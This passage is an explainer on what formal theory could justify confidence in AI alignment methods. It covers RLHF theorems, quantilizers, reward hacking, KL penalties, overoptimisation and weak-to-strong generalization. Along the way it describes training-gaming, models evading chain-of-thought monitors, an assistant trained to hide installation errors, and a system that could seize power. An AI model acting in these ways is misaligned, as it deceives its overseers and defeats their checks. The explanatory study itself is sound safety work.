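# What formal theory would justify confidence in AI alignment methods

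## Alignment methods and what a formal guarantee consists of

AI alignment means making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and an alignment method is any technique meant to achieve this. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combine several of these methods and trust them mainly because the resulting models behave well in tests. Theory lags far behind. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, calls our understanding of them "disproportionately nascent". Researchers disagree about whether good test results are enough to justify trusting the methods, and about what mathematics could add.

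### The methods in use

Most developers start with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They take a base model, a network that has learned to predict text, and ask people to compare or rate its answers. They fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that training maximises roughly

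reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model).

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models of that time as systems of this type. In variants with AI feedback, another language model supplies some or most of the ratings, following written instructions. This makes ratings cheap, but developers have to trust the model that produces them.

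In scalable oversight, people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise the better argument. These procedures are less mature than RLHF. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) claimed that existing methods are inadequate even if no model tries to deceive anyone.

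Interpretability researchers study a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the signals that pass through it to try to work out what it is computing. Developers also monitor models as they work. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer or act, and developers run automatic checks on that text. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, on the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from evaluations in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it shows more about what the model can do than about what it tends to do.

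### Hard cases

A case is hard when people cannot check the output, when the system may behave well only while someone is watching, or when nobody can undo a failure. Each condition is a different reason why we cannot infer future success from past success.

A model may produce a chip design or a long mathematical argument that no available expert can assess. Human feedback rewards answers that raters approve of. Where raters judge well, a model that optimizes for correctness earns the same reward as one that optimizes for convincing raters. A perfect record on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show which of them training has produced, because the two behave differently only where checking fails.

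A model may behave well in tests only because it is being tested. Training-gaming means behaving in whatever way training rewards, for reasons other than the intended ones. A model that games its training and can recognise a test will produce the same test results as a model that does what its developers want. Because of this possibility, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the system throughout its use, since good behaviour at the end of training might not last. For a model that games its training, the change from testing to use is an extreme form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use.

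To address irreversible failures, Buhl and colleagues borrow the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, so developers can notice them and retrain. Good average behaviour is enough if the largest loss from any single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. It is not enough in a high-stakes setting. A coding assistant that gets 99.9 percent of requests right is a fine product, but that average gives little assurance if the remaining 0.1 percent can include deleting the only copy of a hospital's records.

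### The parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a theorem stating that if certain assumptions hold, then a specified property holds, or fails with at most a specified probability. Relying on a guarantee for a real system requires a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and assumptions about that model. The theorem must follow from those assumptions, and the real system must fit the model closely enough for the theorem to apply.

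*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) gives an example of a formal guarantee. Its formal model has a decision-maker whose actions affect the welfare of a society, and a world model, which is a program that predicts what each action would lead to. The main assumption is that these predictions reach a certain accuracy. Under that assumption, the theorem shows how to restrict any existing policy, including one built on a language model, so that the chance of a destructive decision stays below any level δ the designer picks. The paper acknowledges that with an inaccurate world model few actions are verifiably safe, and at some point the restricted policy refuses to do anything. Mathematicians can check the theorem, but no proof can settle whether an actual program predicts an actual society that accurately. Settling that takes measurement and judgement, and most of the disagreement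 about alignment theory is about claims of this sort.

People use "guarantee" loosely for several kinds of assurance that differ a good deal in strength.

A proof about one system concerns a fully specified object, such as a network with fixed weights or an algorithm written out in full. For example, engineers can prove that a certain small network's outputs stay within one range for all inputs in another. The result is mathematically certain, but the proof requires a precise mathematical statement of the desired property, which is easy to write for "the output stays below 10" and very hard for "the answer is honest".

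An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a property will hold if a process gets enough resources, such as data, training and model capacity. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains one of the simplest. It assumes that a trained predictor approaches the ideal answers of Bayesian probability theory with enough computing power, and that a guardrail relying on those ideal answers would be safe enough. It follows that a guardrail relying on the trained predictor is safe enough in the limit. This result does not cover predictors before the limit, and training might produce dangerous ones, so the paper adds a second theorem, with a further assumption, for the intermediate steps.

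Statistical bounds reason from a sample to the population behind it. Gan and colleagues quote one in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at most

√[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N],

where L is the number of bits needed to encode what the system has learned and N is the number of training examples. With L = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap comes to about 6 percentage points. Classical bounds of this family assume that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and as the survey points out, web text does not come that way. Hard cases don't either. The bound also concerns average error, which is the wrong quantity when one failure is enough.

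An informal argument may contain any of these and still prove nothing as a whole. The most developed type is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which an asymptotic guarantee about debate supplies one step, and separate arguments have to show that training actually reached the state the theorem describes and that the setting tolerates some errors. They do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

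### A worked example: the quantilizer

At a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor presented a guarantee that is short enough to follow from beginning to end. Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of AI safety. She addressed the problem of an agent whose goal leaves something out. The abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is assigned to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. An agent that looks for the single most profitable action may well find one that crashes the market.

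Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human trader, would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by the flawed goal and keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under D. It then samples from these actions in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1 it imitates the trader. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions the trader might take.

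The proof takes two lines. The kept actions have total probability q under D, and rescaling them so that they sum to one multiplies each probability by 1/q; discarded actions drop to zero. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of taking any action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this with the detail needed for an action that straddles the cut-off. Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the harm that the goal fails to mention, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

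expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

Suppose that a catastrophe has a loss of 1, everything else has a loss of 0, and the trader causes a catastrophe once in a million actions, a rate of 10⁻⁶. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected loss is at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. For example, if one of a million actions drawn from the trader is catastrophic, the quantilizer chooses at random among the 10,000 most profitable. In the worst case the catastrophic action is among them, and the quantilizer picks it one time in 10,000. A maximiser would pick it every time if it were the most profitable of all.

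The result is attractive because the bound holds no matter how the goal is wrong, as long as the hidden costs are never negative. Taylor also proved a converse, which Carey restates. A strategy that gives any probability to an action the base never takes can perform arbitrarily badly, because all of the hidden cost might come from that action.

All of the safety comes from the base, though. The theorem only guarantees a catastrophe rate at most a hundred times the base's. If the trader's true rate is 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻²; if it is 10⁻², the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that D's expected cost is tiny, which is also the hardest thing to check. A few thousand observations are too few to establish a rate of one in a million. Nor does anyone have the distribution D for human beings. In practice, D would be a network trained to imitate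 people, and its catastrophe rate could differ greatly from theirs.

Cohen and colleagues explain why a good imitator can still be a bad base for a quantilizer. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator has to spread its probability over different actions, including some that the people it learned from would never take. This has little effect on standard measures of imitation. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent but otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as they do. The divergence that imitation training reduces, KL(people ‖ imitator), is then only about 0.01. But if the flawed goal ranks that action highest, the action fills the entire top 1 percent of the imitator's distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always takes it. The theorem still holds with the imitator as base, but the claim that the imitator is as safe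 as the people is false.

The guarantee also depends on less central assumptions that can fail. The bound applies to each choice separately, and at 10⁻⁴ per choice an agent that makes 10,000 independent choices has a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, against about 1 percent for the trader. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can treat a whole course of action as one choice, but then has to know the base's catastrophe rate over the whole course. Another assumption is that hidden costs are never negative. If hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, the base's average may look acceptable only because large benefits happen to offset large harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey shows that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps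 any guarantee.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with faulty goals, including a pinball game in which a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping task, where the theorem gives no guarantee. They did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball, the only task whose hidden costs met the theorem's conditions. These results do not contradict the theorem, which limits expected losses but does not predict typical performance. Carey also notes that the programs differed from the proof in two ways. They learned from samples of the base distribution without access to the distribution itself, and they only approximated Q.

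### The question at issue

RLHF with a KL penalty loosely resembles a quantilizer, since both are meant to improve on a base model without straying far from it. RLHF is far more complicated, though, and the same difficulty arises at a larger scale. UK AISI says in the *Computational Complexity Theory* section of its research agenda that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as empirical observation. Not everyone agrees, and there are six main views on what theory, if any, would justify confidence that alignment methods will work in hard cases.

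Some researchers hold that a mathematical theory of agents and their goals must come first, because without one nobody can say precisely what a proof of alignment should prove. Others, mostly with a background in complexity theory, want to prove that oversight procedures such as debate reward honesty even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. A third group wants to derive a network's behaviour from its weights, to predict how it will handle new inputs without assuming that they resemble earlier ones. Advocates of verification would check an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world and a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Many practitioners think careful testing, gradual release and repair are enough. Still others argue that no adequate guarantee is possible. For example, the preprint *The Alignment Trap* (2025) concludes that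 no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical".

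## What has been proved about training on human feedback

Theorists have shown that RLHF works under some assumptions and fails under others. Nearly all of their results assume the same simplified model of how people give feedback.

### The standard model

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, a and b, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a hidden number r, its true reward, and assumes that the rater picks a with probability

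exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

How often the rater picks each response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each response half the time. If a's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks a 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. The model therefore allows for random mistakes that get rarer as the gap grows, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

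Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters preferred a to b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best fit makes a's reward about 1 higher than b's.

The last step is to train a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, to score well on the fitted reward r̂. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. In the KL penalty, the divergence from the base policy π₀ is

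KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy often gives responses that the base policy almost never gave. If training finds the exact optimum of reward minus β times this divergence, the result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β),

which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealised version of RLHF. With β = 1, an extra point of fitted reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. With β = 0.1, it makes the response about 22,000 times as likely.

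### What comparisons can establish

Joar Skalse and others proved in 2023 that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and see everything that happens, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to an added constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the short proof. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward, so the probabilities give all the differences. Adding the same constant to every total doesn't change which policy is best, so the probabilities also determine the best policy. This guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and requires comparisons that cover everything that could happen.

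For finite data, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. In a language model these would be the signals entering the last layer, with everything before that layer frozen. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights differ from the true ones by at most about

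C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

so four times the data halves the error. The catch is in how the theorem measures the difference. It counts an error in a feature's weight only to the extent that the feature varied between the responses that raters compared. If a feature never varied, its weight can be completely wrong at no cost to the bound.

A policy trained on the fitted reward may then favour those features. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. Regret is the difference in true value between the best available policy and the one obtained. A failure like this can occur when an action appears in a single comparison and wins by luck. The likelihood is then highest when the action's reward is as large as the model permits, so the policy will choose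 it.

One remedy is a pessimistic algorithm, which scores each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any set of weights within the error margin. Regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is modest if the comparisons included the kinds of responses the best policy would give, but it can be enormous otherwise, and developers can't ensure coverage of situations that nobody has encountered yet.

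The error bound also contains a factor of about exp(R), where R is the largest reward the model allows for. This factor is about 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. It arises because raters almost always pick the better of two responses when the rewards are far apart, so their choices carry little information about the size of the gap. This is a problem for catastrophes, where it matters a great deal whether an outcome is bad or a thousand times worse.

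Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to run their algorithm directly on a neural reward model. They see their theorem as a reason to use the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy close to the data.

### A small average error can hide a large one

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. That error is a poor guide to the policy they will get, as a small example shows.

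Suppose that ordinary states (situations the policy can be in) have a true reward of 1 per step, and one rare state has a true reward of −6. The training data contain the rare state once in 10,000 steps. The reward model gives this state +4, an error of 10, and is right everywhere else. The mistake adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the average training error. A test on 1,000 random steps has a 90 percent chance of missing the state. But if the policy can enter the state at every step, training it on the reward model may send it there every time. The policy then gets a modelled reward of 4 per step but a true reward of −6, a regret of 7 per step.

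Any average error above zero leaves this possible, because a state with frequency f can have an error of ε/f while the average error is only ε. Limiting how far behaviour may shift rules it out. If the new policy enters no state more than c times as often as the training data did, its average reward error is at most c times the training error, by the same multiplication that proves the quantilizer bound. A policy that always enters the rare state has c = 10,000, so the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which equals the error in that state.

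A KL penalty discourages large shifts but doesn't impose such a limit. In this example, a strong enough penalty works. The rare state's fitted reward is 3 higher than the others', so if each step is a free choice, the formula for the optimal policy gives odds of 0.0001 × exp(3/β) of choosing it. At β = 1 the policy goes there about once in 500 steps, 20 times as often as before. At β = 0.3 it goes there 69 percent of the time, and at β = 0.2 nearly always.

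If the error is instead 100, at a state that occurs once in 100,000 times, the average error is still 0.001. But the fitted reward is 93 higher there than elsewhere, and β has to exceed 8 to keep the policy out of that state even half the time. At β = 8, an ordinary improvement of one point makes a response only 13 percent more likely, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the disaster also prevents most of the learning.

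### Proxies that no policy can exploit

One solution would be a proxy (the reward used in training) that is safe to optimise however training proceeds. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such proxies exist. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another policy that is truly better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, meaning that a plan that scores higher on it is never worse for the owner. This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

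Even this fails when a robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has an expected proxy score of 0.6 and an expected value to its owner of 0.6. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, has a lower expected proxy score of 0.5 but a higher expected value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can vary freely, even within a small region, a proxy is unhackable only if it scores all policies the same or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If the directions in which two such functions rise fastest differ even slightly, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic,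 are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem is a weaker objection to proxy rewards than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy for dishwashing can count as hackable because some policy that scores low on dishwashing would solve climate change, even though training on dishes would never find that policy. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking in practice. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so the policies it can represent need not fill any region in the theorem's sense.

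*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), replaces this definition with one closer to what developers need. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a policy hacks its reward if it makes commutes longer than they are with typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rules this out for rewards repaired by its method, by proving that the policy that maximises the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This standard is weaker than the impossible one of 2022. However, it only guarantees that training won't make things worse on average, and any rare disasters of the reference policy may remain.

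### When a KL penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out which errors a KL penalty can contain. They write the fitted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The answer depends largely on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls as their size grows. X is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

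An example shows why the tail matters. Suppose the chance of a fitted reward above t is 1/t³ under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average reward by at least about 1 by shifting a probability of 1/t to rewards above t. With t = 1,000, an outcome that used to happen once in a billion tries now happens once in a thousand, and the KL is about 0.013. With t = 1,000,000, the KL is only about 0.00003. The KL approaches zero as t grows, but the gain stays the same. If the chance of a reward above t is instead exp(−t), a light tail, the same shift requires a KL of about 1 for any large t.

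Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that close to the base can hardly be better than it. A policy can therefore have a huge measured reward with no real improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

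They also prove that if the true utility V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong condition, and the result can fail even when errors average zero at each level of quality. In their counterexample, responses of middling quality have large random errors and all other responses have none. Selecting for a very high fitted reward then picks middling responses with large positive errors, so the expected quality is no better than average.

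To see which theorem describes real reward models, Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found in 1 percent of its outputs would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained only about 0.026 in reward. So catastrophic Goodhart probably couldn't happen with those models. Kwa and colleagues add that training might not find catastrophic policies even where they exist. But they think the independence assumption fails in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

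Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap causes problems when the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, so it has no incentive to avoid larger ones. The same problem applies to any irreversible failure.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Two years before *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimising a language model heavily against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how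 the gold model scored its outputs.

They used two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score; its KL from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold score followed

- d(A − B·d) for best-of-n
- d(A − B·log d) for reinforcement learning,

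with constants A and B that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By simple calculus, the best-of-n curve is back at zero, no better than the base model, at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted, without deriving them from a theory. They did put the best-of-n formula to a fair test: they settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the height of the peak predictable.

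"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, in its reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The paper cautions that this finding may depend on the settings used.

If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. The falling part of the curve therefore shows that the errors were not of this kind. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because the features that earn a response an undeserved score also tend to make it worse. If so, their positive theorem, which assumes independence, does not apply even in an ordinary laboratory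 setting.

Some methods train the language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods overoptimize too, and that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues supply some of the missing theory. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and whoever selects the comparisons does so without knowing the rewards. They prove that no method can then improve the average reward by more than

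σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, data limit the gain to about 5.2σ. Doubling the data raises this to 5.3σ. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data, since a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose with √(log M), as the theorem suggests, and the fits explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

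However, the theorem does not explain the decline. Its upper limit on how much good the feedback can do applies to any method, and the proof that a method can come close to this limit uses an ideal proxy, the average true reward given all the comparisons. With this proxy, expected fitted reward equals expected true reward, so over-optimisation can't happen. The theorem therefore leaves open how much harm a flawed reward model can do.

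All these experiments treat the judge as correct by definition. They measure the gap between a reward model and its raters. When people cannot check the output, there is also a gap between the raters' judgements and the truth.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse this second gap. In their model, the AI system sees the full state of the world, but the raters see only partial observations of it. The raters form a belief about what happened and compare behaviours according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value they expect, not the true value. If developers then apply standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons, and the state determines what the raters see, the policy that is optimal under the learned reward is the one whose behaviour looks best to the raters.

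In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are made up for illustration. A successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2, because the user finds out too late. Success and hidden failure both leave a clean log. Raters who see a clean log assign probability 0.9 to success, so they value it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The reward model learns 0.7 for a hidden failure and −1 for a visible one, so training favours hiding the error. More comparisons make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but don't move it closer to the true value of −2.

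The paper defines two ways such a policy can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, it makes raters overestimate its performance more than they would overestimate that of the truly best policy. In overjustification, it sacrifices true performance to keep raters from underestimating it, for instance by cluttering its output with verbose logs. The main theorem is that if the policy RLHF favours is not truly the best one, it has at least one of these faults. Neither fault requires any intention to deceive, because training favours whichever policy earns the most reward.

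Developers who knew exactly what raters believe, given what they see, could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback then determines the true values up to a constant and a remaining set of possibilities that they call the ambiguity. Sometimes the ambiguity is empty and the correction works, but in other realistic cases it is large enough to permit unlimited regret. In the installation example, a value of 0.7 for a clean log fits both a success worth 1 with a hidden failure worth −2 and a success worth 0.5 with a hidden failure worth 2.5. No amount of feedback can distinguish these two possibilities unless some other observation separates them.

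The paper acknowledges that people do not actually choose by this formula, but predicts that real raters will cause problems at least as bad. The result is unusual in the theory of RLHF because its assumptions come closest to a hard case and it predicts failure. Debate and related procedures try to change those assumptions by giving the rater more information.

### Weak supervisors and stronger models

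Perhaps a capable model can learn from flawed supervision and end up better than its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar and colleagues, 2024) has the basic theorem. A weak model labels data, and a strong model learns to predict the labels. Under the theorem's assumptions,

error of the strong model ≤ error of the weak model − misfit.

Here error means the average squared distance from the truth, and misfit means the average squared distance between the strong model's answers and the weak model's labels. The strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the misfit. For example, if the weak model's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15.

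The proof is geometric and assumes that the set of functions the strong model can learn contains the true function and is convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's. The triangle formed by the supervisor, the strong model and the true function then has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the strong model, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The paper also proves a version for finite data and a true function slightly outside the set, with small extra error terms.

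The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor's errors, which may be biased and systematic. But the strong model avoids only the errors it cannot reproduce. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) points out that if the strong model can reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. For example, if human raters overrate confident answers, a model that represents confidence internally can learn that bias. More capable models can presumably represent more of our mistakes, so the guaranteed gain may shrink as models become more capable and we need it more.

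Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to other measures of error, including one based on KL divergence, for which developers have to reverse the usual order of the two models in the training objective. They still assume that the strong model can represent the truth. Developers can estimate the misfit on fresh data without knowing any true answers, which would be useful where people can't check the answers themselves. The guarantee covers only the chosen measure of error, and a lower error by that measure need not mean more correct answers.

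*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth. Its bounds average the error over the models that training might produce as well as over data, so they give a weaker guarantee for the one model a company deploys. All of these theorems also measure average error, so they don't rule out the rare state that is wrong by 10. They don't cover training-gaming either.

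### The assumptions in hard cases

| Result | Main assumptions | Do they hold in hard cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited comparisons identify the best policy (Skalse and others, 2023) | Raters see everything and err only at random; comparisons cover everything that could happen | No. People who can't check an output may all err in the same direction |
| A pessimistic fit gives low regret (Zhu and colleagues) | Reward is linear in known features; errors are random; comparisons cover what the best policy does | Unlikely. New situations lack coverage, and neural reward models aren't linear in fixed features |
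| Only trivial or equivalent proxies are unhackable (Skalse and colleagues) | Policies vary freely; any disagreement in ranking counts | Only roughly, but no proof shows that learned rewards escape the problem |
| Weaker KL penalties give ever higher true utility (Kwa and colleagues) | Errors and utility are light-tailed and independent | Probably not. Independence seems to fail even in ordinary cases |
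| High reward is possible with almost no KL and no real gain (Kwa and colleagues) | Fitted reward is heavy-tailed | Unknown. Two small open models looked mostly light-tailed |
| Gains grow at most with √(log M) (Aouad and colleagues) | True rewards are independent and normally distributed | Doubtful where a few outcomes are catastrophic |
| RLHF favours what looks good to raters (Lang and colleagues) | Raters judge from partial observations, which the state determines; data are unlimited | Largely, when people can't see what a system did. The result is a warning |
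| A strong model beats its supervisor by the misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | The truth lies in a convex set of functions the strong model can learn; average error is what matters | Unknown for the truth; no for average error when one failure is enough |

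## The view that a theory of agents must come first

The theorems about RLHF start from a true reward, a policy and a rater, and concern how close training brings the policy to the reward. Researchers in agent foundations think nobody understands these starting points well enough. They study agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, and ask what it means for a system to have a goal, how it can reason about a world too large for it to model, and when it would let people correct it. Much of this work began at MIRI, where Taylor worked on the quantilizer. On this view, developers without a theory of agents can keep getting good test results without knowing what those results imply about hard cases.

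### Soares's three obstacles

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that AI researchers once hoped to understand minds and gave up when larger networks and more data turned out to work faster. He expects powerful AI systems to steer towards outcomes over long periods, because people are trying to build systems that do. He also expects those outcomes to be correlated in odd ways with what training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up with a tangle of preferences, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than a taste for whatever helps them pass on their genes.

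The first obstacle Soares describes is that research that helps people aim an AI system probably also helps them make it more capable. He predicts that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Untangling it would make the system easier to direct but also faster and more accurate, and he guesses that the capability gains would come first. He expects the same to happen if people use AI systems to do alignment research. He supports this forecast with analogies but no measurements.

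The second obstacle is telling real solutions from false ones. Suppose governments halted AI development and then had to decide who could resume. One company reports that its model rarely says anything offensive, another that its model can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third that it has set AI systems to inform on each other. Soares thinks officials could not judge between these claims, especially when the right answer may be that nobody has a good enough plan. If several teams had competing, detailed theories of how AI minds work, officials could at least listen to what the teams agreed on.

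The last obstacle would remain even if a good theory existed. At some point people will use an AI system that could seize power if it wanted to, and no earlier test will have given it a real chance to do so. Soares compares this to making a man mock-dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. He knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. A theory of cognition could help testers create states of mind in the laboratory that resemble the one the system would have with real power, but they would have to rely on the theory to judge the resemblance. A theory can pass many tests and still fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light.

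Only the second obstacle is a straightforward argument for more theory. It also depends least on Soares's forecasts, because test results alone can't distinguish a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one in hard cases. The first obstacle makes theory dangerous to develop, and the third limits how far anyone should trust it. Soares accepts this, and would rather stop AI development entirely and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. His fallback is to "make AI a science again".

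His history also drew criticism from Shankar Sivarajan, who compared it to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. A commenter quotes the comparison under another essay.

### The rocket analogy

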